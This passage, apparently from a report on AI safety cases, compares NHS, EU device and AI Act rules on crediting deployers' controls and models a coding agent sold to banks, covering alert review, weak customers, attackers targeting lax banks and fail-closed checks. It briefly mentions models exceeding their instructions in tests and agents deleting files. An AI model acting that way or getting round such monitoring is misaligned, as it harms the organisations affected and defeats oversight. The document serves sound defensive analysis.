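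The documents that exist may also be poor. The study did not assess their quality, and its authors know of safety cases that organisations barely adapted from a template or took from another organisation without fitting them to local conditions. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after only nine to 12 hours of instruction. NHS England has promised example hazard logs for note-taking tools, but its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* schedules further support of this kind throughout 2026 and 2027, by which time many hospitals will have written their own.

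### Measuring whether doctors check

A hospital can have both safety cases and still not know whether its doctors notice when a draft note omits an allergy. Counting how often they edit drafts would not show this, because a doctor who rewrites every note for style could still miss the omission each time, and one who changes very little may have had good drafts. For the same reason, the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't show how well people review them.

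Ordinary audits would also take too long. Suppose the hospital audits 500 notes a month, and patients mentioned an allergy in 50 of those consultations. If one in 500 drafts from such consultations omits the allergy, the auditors would see an omission once every ten months on average. Doctors would have to catch 29 omissions in a row to support a failure probability of 0.1, and the auditors would need more than 20 years to see that many.

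The hospital should therefore plant omissions, as a developer might plant alerts. It can't risk leaving a false note in a patient's record, so it would have to use simulated consultations or have the software restore the missing line before filing the note. The second method is better because it tests doctors during real work, but the manufacturer would have to build it into the product.

Auditors also need something to compare the note with. NHS England tells hospitals to ask whether users can review the transcript, and how long the supplier keeps recordings and transcripts for audit. If the hospital keeps only the approved notes, auditors cannot tell whether a patient has no allergies or the tool left one out. Even with a transcript, they can miss some omissions. If the tool misheard "penicillin", the word will be missing from both the transcript and the note, and only the recording or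 the doctor's memory can reveal the mistake.

The doctor's memory is not a fully independent check on the tool, because background noise or an unfamiliar accent can make the patient hard for both to understand. The doctor may then miss the allergy in the same consultations where the tool does, so a test that uses clearly spoken recordings would overstate how many omissions doctors catch.

### A signature on each side

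The two standards have an advantage over a general instruction to "review all output" because each control appears in a document that a particular organisation has to produce, with a clinician involved at both the manufacturer and the hospital. The manufacturer has to tell the hospital that its product depends on the doctor's check, and the hospital can see this before it buys and can refuse. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for certain supplier contracts, the manufacturer's documents must also be fit for deploying organisations to use.

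Each side may wrongly assume that the other has dealt with the problem. One NHS body told Oskrochi and colleagues that it did not ask for DCB0129 documents when it bought software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it did not record whether suppliers had provided them. A manufacturer could likewise assume that doctors will read their notes because their profession expects it.

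The wording of the standards makes this worse. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) points out that the standards do not properly define "existing controls" or "retained risk control measures", although both affect the starting estimate of risk. As a result, organisations fill in their hazard logs very differently.

For the missing allergy, this could lead the two sides to credit the same check twice. The manufacturer starts with 200 omissions a year, credits its allergy field with a factor of 10 and the doctor's check with another, and reports two. The hospital takes that figure as the risk from the software alone and credits its doctors again:

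2 × 0.1 = 0.2 omissions a year

If doctors catch nine omissions in ten, they miss two a year, ten times the hospital's estimate. If they catch only half, they miss ten a year, 50 times the estimate. Each log looks sensible by itself, so a reader can spot the mistake only by comparing them. The manufacturer could prevent it by stating both yearly figures, 20 without the doctor's check and two with it.

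An outsider would be unlikely to notice. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central body that monitors compliance. According to NHS England's guidance, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may look for evidence that staff have been trained in a new technology. Liability may also make hospitals more careful. NHS England warns that a claim can fall on the hospital if the supplier does not accept responsibility. SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, advises that liability for using a non-compliant tool lies with the organisation or the individual clinician. But this liability gives the manufacturer no evidence that anyone has checked a note.

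Oskrochi and colleagues recommend outside accountability, a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for hospitals to share theirs. Sharing hospitals' safety cases would help manufacturers most, provided manufacturers could read them too. A manufacturer could then see which hospitals had accepted its controls, and offer help to the others or stop supplying them.

### What AI companies ask of their customers

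AI companies also give duties to their customers, but in the terms and guidance described so far, they don't ask for a safety case in return. The customers are like a hospital that has received a list of transferred controls and never replied. OpenAI's approved cyber customers are responsible for everything done under their credentials, but they don't have to explain how they will isolate or supervise an agent, or name someone who will make sure they do. Anthropic likewise didn't ask customers for a plan for handling alerts in its September announcement.

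The exchange of documents would carry over easily to AI. For each control that depends on the customer, a developer could state the risk with and without it, and ask the customer to return a signed entry that names an owner and describes the training and monitoring. If the developer withheld access until the entry arrived, it would not have to rely on customers to comply unprompted. NHS organisations often fail to do so even though the law requires it. But a bank or software firm has no equivalent of the clinical safety officer, and no common standard for what to write. The hazards are also harder to list, because a general-purpose agent can do very different work for each customer, whereas a note-taking tool does much the same job in every hospital. The developer may therefore not know which controls to hand over until the customer has described its plans. The developer also could not credit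 a control from a signed entry without test results, such as the share of planted alerts that the customer's staff caught.

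## Instructions to users in European device and AI law

In England, a manufacturer of health software can transfer a control to the hospital in writing. European medical device law has had to settle the more basic question of whether giving users written information reduces risk at all, which regulators and manufacturers disagreed about for much of the 2010s. The EU's AI Act now ranks controls in a similar order, and it raises the same question for a developer that relies on a deployer's legal duties.

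### The order of controls

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to consider three kinds of risk control in order. They first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design and manufacture. If they can't eliminate a risk, they add protective measures, such as alarms. Last, they provide "information for safety" (warnings, precautions and contra-indications, which are reasons not to use a device on certain patients) and train users where appropriate. They must also tell users about any remaining risks.

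A bedside monitor that runs on mains electricity could give a technician a fatal shock during a repair. The manufacturer could redesign it to run on a low-voltage battery or, if that is impractical, fit a switch that cuts the power when anyone opens the case. It could also tell technicians to unplug the monitor first, an example from the Johner Institute's *Risk mitigation through information*. Unlike the battery, the instruction protects only technicians who know it and follow it.

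### The dispute over warnings

The international device standard ISO 14971 counts information for safety as a risk control. In 2010 the European Commission formally objected to the way European device law relied on the standard. The next European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), kept the standard's requirements but added annexes listing where those requirements differed from EU law.

One difference concerned residual risks, the risks that remain after all controls. The device directive then in force required manufacturers to inform users about them. Under the annex's interpretation of this requirement, the information could not reduce the risks any further, so manufacturers could not claim any risk reduction for it. *ISO 14971*, by the certification company LRQA, explains that in practice a manufacturer should not lower a risk score if the only control it has added is a label or a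 warning in the instructions.

This rule prevented an obvious abuse. Without it, a manufacturer could have halved its risk estimate for each of eight warnings and claimed a risk reduction factor of 256 without changing the device. But the rule was hard to reconcile with another part of the same annex, which required manufacturers to apply every kind of control, even after the first had made the risk acceptable, unless a further control would not improve safety. If information never reduced risk, it could never have improved safety, so manufacturers would have had no reason to use it as a control.

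Notified bodies, the organisations that check many devices before manufacturers can sell them in the EU, proposed a solution. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) distinguishes instructions from disclosures of residual risk. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could count "Unplug the monitor before opening it" as a risk control because it tells the technician how to avoid a shock. The manufacturer could not claim that a disclosure such as "This monitor contains dangerous voltages" made harm less likely. Auditors would also check whether the manufacturer had shown that its instructions were effective.

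The Commission had not accepted the paper, and the group that wrote it included staff from Philips, Siemens and other manufacturers, which had an interest in getting credit for their instructions. The distinction is still sensible, because a disclosure can help a hospital decide whether to buy the monitor, but a technician who has to repair it needs instructions.

### What a manufacturer can claim now

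The Medical Device Regulation lists information for safety among the ways to reduce risk, and puts the duty to disclose residual risks in a separate sentence. This removed the basis for the 2012 annex's argument. Van Vroonhoven (2022) writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that the standard's 2019 edition no longer conflicts with EU law on risk management. He works for Philips and was a member of the 2014 group, but the EU has also formally listed the 2019 edition, with a 2021 amendment, as a standard that supports the regulation.

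A manufacturer can claim risk reduction for an instruction that tells users what to do or avoid, but not for a list of residual risks. It must first have reduced the risk as far as it can through design and protective measures. It must also verify that the instruction works and record the result.

Manufacturers usually verify instructions in usability tests, in which people similar to the intended users try to operate the device. They can run these tests before the device goes on sale, so the results don't show what technicians at a particular hospital do. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after the sale and to change their controls if necessary.

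The regulation puts training in the same category as a leaflet, and van Vroonhoven describes it as one means of providing information for safety. Training doesn't automatically earn more credit than a leaflet. But a manufacturer may never know who read a leaflet, while one that runs the training can record who attended and test them at the end.

Suppose tests show that 60% of technicians leave the monitor plugged in if nobody tells them otherwise, 20% do so after receiving a leaflet, and 5% do so after training. The leaflet reduces the risk by a factor of 3 and the training by a factor of 12. Two years later, half of the trained technicians have left, and their replacements have had only the leaflet:

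0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

The factor has fallen from 12 to 4.8, although the training is as good as before. To keep claiming 12, a manufacturer has to train the replacements too, or get evidence that the hospital trains them.

Manufacturers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use they did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. If technicians often leave the monitor plugged in to see the display while they work, the manufacturer can't dismiss this as disobedience and needs to include the switch.

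### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main safety duties to high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act calls the organisation that puts the system on the market, usually the developer, the "provider".

Suppose the insurer from earlier sections buys a tool that ranks job applicants. As adopted in 2024, the Act divides the work as follows:

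| Article | Developer of the tool | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Reduces risks through design, then other controls, then information and training, until the remaining risk is acceptable | No direct duty |
| 13: instructions | Explains the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and maintenance | Receives the instructions |
| 14: human oversight | Builds oversight measures into the tool, identifies measures for the insurer to carry out, or both | Carries out the measures left to it |
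| 26: deployer's duties | Receives reports of risks and serious incidents | Follows the instructions, assigns competent and trained people to oversee the tool, monitors it and keeps its logs |
| 72: monitoring after sale | Collects and analyses data on how the tool performs throughout its life | May supply some of the data |

Article 9 follows the same order as device law. When developers try to reduce risks from the tool's use, they must also consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect the deployer to have. A developer could therefore rely on more expertise if the tool is for large companies with specialist recruiters than if it is for restaurant owners.

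Article 14 matters most for crediting a deployer's controls, because it lets the developer either build human oversight into the tool or assign it to the deployer. The developer could program the tool so that it can't send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. The developer could also tell the insurer to give recruiters enough time to read rejected applications and the authority to overrule the ranking. The developer can test the first measure itself, but the second depends on the insurer's staffing.

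None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Until December 2027, the developer of the recruitment tool can't even cite Article 26 as a reason to expect that the insurer will appoint someone to oversee the tool.

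### When a deployer becomes the provider

The insurer might instead set up a general-purpose AI agent to sort job applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The insurer would then have to manage the risks and write the instructions itself, possibly with little information about how the agent works.

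The agent's developer might not avoid these duties by forbidding use in recruitment in its terms of service. Under the draft, if a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. An exclusion in the terms is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For example, if the terms prohibit sorting job applications but the website shows a recruiter using the system to sort them, the system would probably be high-risk.

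Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the draft treats oversight as a condition for complying with the rules. A developer therefore can't use the insurer's reviewer to avoid the high-risk rules, and must show that the reviewer can oversee the tool effectively.

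### Can a developer assume that deployers obey the law?

A developer can reasonably argue that the EU AI Act allows it to credit a deployer's operational controls. Article 14 expressly allows developers to leave some oversight to deployers, which would make little sense if developers had to assume that deployers would ignore it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and appoint trained people, so a developer can say that this is the training "to be expected" under Article 9. The Act's definition of intended purpose also includes the conditions of use that the developer specifies. The developer of a hiring tool could specify that a trained recruiter must review every rejection, and argue that anyone who skips the review is using a different system from the one it assessed.

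Deployers also have a reason to comply, because breaching Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so it doesn't make the developer responsible for running the deployer's operations.

The argument from foreseeable misuse leads to the opposite conclusion. Article 9 also requires the developer to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. An insurer that skips the review is using the tool outside its intended purpose, but the developer can easily foresee that a busy recruiter will accept every ranking. If the developer defines proper use more narrowly, it has to assess more ordinary behaviour as misuse.

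The 2026 amendment places duties on both deployers and developers for the same harm. It prohibits deployers from using AI to create sexual images of people without their consent. It also prohibits developers from selling a system that could foreseeably and reproducibly create such images, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards that account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A developer can't defend itself by saying that its customers are already breaking the law. This rule covers only the new prohibitions, so it doesn't settle what Article 9 requires of a recruitment tool, but it shows that lawmakers did not assume a duty on deployers would be enough.

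The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff in Article 4. Developers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Article 26 requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but a developer has less reason than before to assume that anyone else at the insurer understands the tool.

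The Commission's draft guidelines deal only with whether a system is high-risk, so they do not resolve the question. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on the duties of developers and deployers and on responsibilities along the supply chain. None of these guidelines would bind the courts, even when final.

The two arguments partly concern different questions, legal responsibility and reliability. The Act may well allow a developer to assign a control to the deployer and blame the deployer for neglecting it. But in a safety case the developer has to estimate how often the control works, and a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whoever is at fault. The legal duty is some evidence that deployers will comply, but it can be weak evidence. When NHS organisations held a manufacturer's safety case, they also had their own, as the law requires, only about two-thirds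 of the time.

Suppose deployers of the recruitment tool complied at the same rate, and reviewers caught nine wrongful rejections in ten where they did the work and none elsewhere. The proportion missed would be:

0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 1 ≈ 0.4

Across all customers, the review would reduce the risk by a factor of about 2.5, not 10. At an individual company, the factor would be either 10 or 1, and the developer would need evidence from that company to know which.

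Article 72 could help supply this evidence, because it makes the developer responsible for collecting performance data. But Article 26 doesn't clearly require the insurer to routinely report how often recruiters overrule the tool, or the results of tests with planted errors. It mainly requires the insurer to report risks and incidents, and to keep logs under its control for at least six months. A developer that wants to credit the review in its safety case should require the override figures and test results in the contract, as it would for a vetted cyber customer.

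### What the code of practice asks of model developers

A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with a separate part of the Act. Developers who sign it agree to tell companies that build systems on their models about each model's capabilities, limitations and permitted uses. Those with the most capable models also agree to monitor them after release and to give other companies and users a way to report serious incidents. The information goes mostly to the companies building on the models, although a developer could learn from the incident reports where its assumptions about those companies were wrong.

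The code is more detailed about responsibility inside the developer, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the relevant commitment. Developers have to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer could use this structure to put a named person in charge of each assumption about deployers, although the structure itself doesn't show that deployers' controls work. If a safety case relies on customers reviewing alerts, for example, that person would collect the evidence, and someone in the assurance role would check it.

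### Warnings about AI agents

The distinction between disclosing a risk and telling users how to avoid it applies well to AI agents. A developer that warns in a system card that its agent sometimes deletes files has disclosed a risk, and should claim no credit for the warning. An instruction to run the agent in a sandbox could earn credit if tests show that customers can follow it and that the sandbox contains the agent. However, the developer would have to repeat these tests for each new model, while a test of a medical device can remain useful for years. Device manufacturers also usually leave sabotage out of their analysis, although van Vroonhoven notes that they may have to foresee hacking. A developer worried about stolen keys and dishonest employees can't leave sabotage out, and an instruction gives no protection against someone who intends to disobey it. Many agents will also fall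 outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The insurer's coding agent would probably not be high-risk if it only writes ordinary business software, so Article 26 would not require anyone at the insurer to oversee it.

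## A worked example with a coding agent in a bank

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent to banks and wants to show that the agent will rarely attack computer systems outside the bank. An attack could start when the agent exceeds its instructions, as models did in Irregular's tests, or when someone directs it through a stolen login. Anthropic has seen misuse involving logins stolen from business customers. Help Net Security describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

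The fragment of a safety case that follows covers only this hazard, and every number in it is illustrative:

- Each bank sees one dangerous demand a year, meaning one attempt that would succeed if nothing stopped it.
- The developer's own safeguards, such as filters and the model's refusals, fail with probability 0.05.
- Alert review by the bank's analysts fails with probability 0.1, which matches the factor of 10 that chemical plants allow at most for alarm response.
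- The bank's limits on outgoing connections also fail with probability 0.1.

The limits on outgoing connections protect against a thief only if the login works solely inside the bank's computing environment. Otherwise the thief could run the agent outside that environment, where the bank's limits don't apply.

### Three banks

Bank A has shown that both of its layers work and that they are independent. Separate teams run them through separate accounts. At bank B, one team runs both layers through one administrator account. Bank C says it runs both layers but has given the developer no evidence.

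| Bank | Calculation | Accidents a year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| B | 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| C | 1 × 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 years |

Bank C may in fact be as safe as bank A, but without evidence its layers earn no credit.

Bank B gets a single credit because of a bound that *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses when nobody has shown that two controls fail independently. Two controls can't fail together more often than either one fails alone. If each fails one time in ten, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 0.1, and a cautious safety case uses 0.1. Some process engineers do the same. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* describes a conservative method in which one failed control loop cancels the credit for every other loop on the same computer.

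This may be too harsh on bank B. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives an example of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. The system would fail 33.8% of the time if the components failed independently, and about 37% of the time with the degree of association the paper measured, a relative increase of only about a tenth. But the paper presents this as an illustration, not a limit, and failures in two layers that share an administrator could be much more strongly associated.

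The single credit can also be too generous. If the thief stole the administrator's login, they can switch off both layers, and bank B deserves no credit against that attack.

### A thousand banks

Now suppose the developer has 1,000 customers. Of these, 950 run both layers as well as bank A does, and the other 50 don't run them at all:

950 × 0.0005 + 50 × 0.05 = 2.975 accidents a year

If all 1,000 banks ran the layers, there would be 0.5 accidents a year. The 50 weak banks are 5% of customers but account for 84% of accidents.

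The same calculation works for any group of customers. Let q be the share of banks that don't run the controls, and p the chance that both layers fail at a bank that does, here 0.01. A demand reaches a bank that runs the controls with probability 1 − q, and gets past them with probability p. With probability q, it reaches a bank that doesn't run them and gets past every time:

effective failure probability = (1 − q)p + q

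0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595

The bank-run layers therefore reduce the risk across all customers by a factor of about 17, not 100. Even if the layers never failed where banks ran them, the effective failure probability would still be q, so the factor can never exceed 1/q, which is 20 here.

The developer would therefore do better to spend its money on getting more banks to run the existing layers than on improving them. Improving the layers enough to cut p from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the factor from 17 to just under 20, whereas persuading 40 of the 50 weak banks to run the existing layers would raise it to 50.

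The developer also has to estimate q. If it inspected about 60 of the 1,000 banks and found both layers running at all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its customers were weak. To lower that 5% to 1%, it would need about 260 inspections with the same result. It would have to choose the banks at random, because a bank that has stopped reading its alerts is unlikely to volunteer for inspection.

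### When attackers choose the bank

The formula assumes that dangerous demands are spread evenly across banks. That is reasonable for an agent's own mistakes but less reasonable for theft, because thieves do better at banks with weak controls.

In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of at least 165 customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data. Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues* reported that the security firm Mandiant traced every break-in to customers that had not set up multi-factor login and proper access control. Computer Weekly reported that Snowflake had found no break-in to its own corporate systems. The criminals didn't need to know in advance which customers had weak controls, because they could try a stolen password and see whether it was enough to log in.

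Other attackers check for logging before they run a model. KodeKloud recounts a case, documented by the security firm Sysdig, in which someone took over a company's Amazon account, confirmed that it kept no logs of its AI use, and then ran several models, including Claude.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 dangerous demands a year fall on the 50 weak banks:

500 × 0.0005 + 500 × 0.05 = 25.25 accidents a year

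If no bank ran these layers, there would be 50. The layers now reduce the risk by a factor of only about 2, although 95% of the banks run them well. This is because the risk depends on the share of demands that reach weak banks, rather than the share of banks that are weak. If attackers could still find the weak banks easily, cutting their number from 50 to 10 might reduce the risk very little.

A mixture of causes gives a result in between. If half of all demands came from the agent's own mistakes, spread evenly across the banks, and the other half came from thieves, who sent half of theirs to the weak banks, then 27.5% of all demands would fall on the weak banks. The factor would be about 3.5.

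Past records may not reveal this problem. Srivastava points out that the number of attempts at misuse changes in response to the system and its controls. A developer could measure attacks spread evenly across banks this year, then find them concentrated on a few banks next year, once thieves have learned which ones are easy targets.

### Terms for each credit

The developer should specify when a credit ends. Srivastava proposes labeling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, a review date, an expiry date where appropriate, and the changes that would invalidate it. Nobody has tested whether such labeling leads to better decisions, but it suits controls that a bank can drop within a week.

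If the safety case for bank A took effect on 1 January 2027, its entries could look like this:

| | Developer's safeguards | Alert review | Limits on outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | They miss at most one dangerous demand in 20. | In attacks lasting four hours or more, analysts cancel the login within two hours at least nine times in ten. | They block at least nine in ten attempts to reach an address that is not on the bank's list. |
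| Evidence | Staged attacks by outside testers | Unannounced staged attacks in the bank's own account, on every shift | Automated connection attempts from inside the agent's environment |
| Minimum standard | No misses in 59 varied attacks | At most one miss in 46 attacks | No misses in 29 varied attempts, and the agent can't edit the list |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
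| Trigger for withdrawal | A new model, or a new way around the filters | A second miss, or a shift without an analyst | Any forbidden connection that succeeds, a new model, or a change to the network rules |

As with the levels of proof for drone operators, the minimum standard applies to each layer separately.

Unlike a planted alert, which tests only an analyst's response, the staged attacks also test whether the monitoring software detects them. The claim excludes attacks that last less than four hours, because the analysts might not have time to stop them. For those attacks, alert review gets no credit and bank A's estimate rises to 0.005 accidents a year.

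The standard for alert review allows one miss because requiring teams to catch all 29 attacks would reject many good teams. A team that misses one attack in 50 on average would fail that test 44% of the time. With 46 attacks and one permitted miss, the evidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1 is just as strong, but the same team would fail only about 23% of the time. The developer must choose the rule before testing begins, because if it added attacks whenever a bank did badly, weak teams could pass by luck.

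Small tests also support less credit than their raw results suggest. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with a control switched off, and 1 of 80 does with it switched on. The measured risk falls by a factor of 24, but after allowing for chance in both results, the test supports a factor of only about 2.4.

The independence of the two controls needs its own entry, because bank A's second credit depends on it. The developer could lock the alert team's account during a test and check whether the connection limits still hold, then lock the account that manages the connection limits and check whether the alerts still work. If one person later gains control of both accounts, the developer should withdraw one of the two credits, because bank A would then be in the same position as bank B.

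The gap between checks also affects q. Suppose that 10% of banks stop running their layers each year, and that the developer checks once a year and immediately cuts off any bank that has stopped. The share of weak banks then rises from zero just after a check to 10% just before the next one, averaging 5% over the year, as in the example above. Monthly checks would reduce the average to about 0.4% and raise the factor from 17 to about 71. Daily checks would raise it to nearly 99.

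Access needs both evidence and an expiry date. CyberMaterial reports that one login used in the Snowflake attacks was linked to malware that infected a computer in November 2020. A password stolen then apparently still worked more than three years later.

Withdrawing a credit raises the estimated risk but doesn't make the bank any safer, so the developer has to act on the new estimate. For example, the developer could let the agent read code but not run it until the bank passes the test again.

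### Turning a promise into a precondition

A technical precondition is a requirement that software checks before the agent can work. Amazon already uses a simple one. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers normally have to choose a setting that lets AWS store and review their traffic before they can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. If a customer has chosen a stricter privacy setting, AWS blocks the request and returns an error.

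That check shows that the customer has given permission, not that anyone reviews the traffic. It also has exceptions. AWS can approve zero data retention for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and a large bank may well be eligible. If the customer holds the logs, the developer needs a precondition that depends on the logs themselves.

The service could fail closed, as suggested earlier for Anthropic's customers. The bank's storage would return a receipt for each record, and if a receipt didn't arrive within a minute, the service would refuse further requests until the records were complete again.

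The developer can then count receipts and refusals on its own servers instead of trusting the bank's promise between audits. It can also test the mechanism by disconnecting the storage in a trial account and checking that the agent stops. A bank could still delete a record after sending the receipt, so the storage should also prevent deletion for a fixed period.

A receipt doesn't show that anyone reads the alerts, but the developer can build a similar check around the staged attacks. Each attack uses a test login, and the correct response is to cancel that login. The developer's servers can check whether the login still works after two hours. If it does, the agent loses its permission to run code until someone at the bank responds. This check is better than asking the analyst to click "reviewed", which a script could do. For the connection limits, a small program can try to reach a forbidden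 address before each session, as in the check proposed for Irregular's test environments.

Anthropic uses both a promise and a precondition in its verification programme for security work. Applicants attest to the security controls for the level of access they want, which is a promise. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is open only to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is a precondition. After the 2024 attacks, Snowflake also began planning to require controls such as multi-factor login, according to CyberMaterial.

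If checks like these covered both layers and cut off all 50 weak banks, attackers would have to try the other 950. Even if all 1,000 demands a year moved there, the result would be:

1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 accidents a year

That is about a fiftieth of the 25.25 accidents in the example where attackers choose weak banks. Preconditions are therefore the best defense against attackers who choose their targets, because they remove the weak banks instead of just lowering the average.

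The drawback is that a fault in a cloud provider's storage service could stop the agent at hundreds of banks at once. Banks will reasonably ask for an emergency override. But a bank that leaves its override on is a weak bank again, and if 50 banks did so, q would return to 5%. An override should therefore reduce the agent's permissions while it is on and end automatically after a few hours.

### If the probabilities are guesses

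No developer has published good data on how often banks face such attacks or how often their analysts miss them, so the inputs above are guesses. The results below show the effect of changing one input at a time, with demands spread evenly.

| Change | Accidents a year at 1,000 banks | Factor from bank-run layers | Upper limit, 1/q | Share from weak banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.975 | 17 | 20 | 84% |
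| Ten demands a year at each bank | 29.75 | 17 | 20 | 84% |
| Developer's safeguards fail with probability 0.2 | 11.9 | 17 | 20 | 84% |
| Each bank-run layer fails with probability 0.3 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 20 | 37% |
| 1% of banks are weak | 1.0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 20% of banks are weak | 10.4 | 4.8 | 5 | 96% |

The number of accidents varies 30-fold, so the developer can't use it to argue that the agent is safe enough. The developer would first need evidence for the number of demands and for its own safeguards. But neither input affects the factor, so the developer can compare ways of improving the banks' controls without that evidence.

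The limit of 1/q holds whatever the other numbers are, and the order of the three banks stays the same as long as each layer stops some attacks. The advice to concentrate on weak banks depends more on the example's numbers. If each layer failed 30% of the time, the banks that run the layers would cause most of the accidents, and better layers would help more than the example suggests.

Precise-looking estimates can also hide how much doubt has built up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows, for one fragment of a safety case, that if any single input had a probability of 0.95, all the others would have to be certain to give 95% confidence in the conclusion. Under a cautious rule in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the doubt about a conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims behind it. Even if the developer knew the number of demands, bank A's figure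 would rest on four claims, one for each layer and one for independence. With 5% doubt about each, the developer could have up to 20% doubt that the rate is as low as 0.0005.

The formula also works for doubt about a single bank, which is similar to the doubt about a drone operator's maintenance programme. If the developer is 95% sure that bank A still runs both layers, the estimated accident rate rises from one in 2,000 years to one in about 340 years. To claim even a factor of 50 for the layers, the developer would have to be 99% sure that bank A still runs them.
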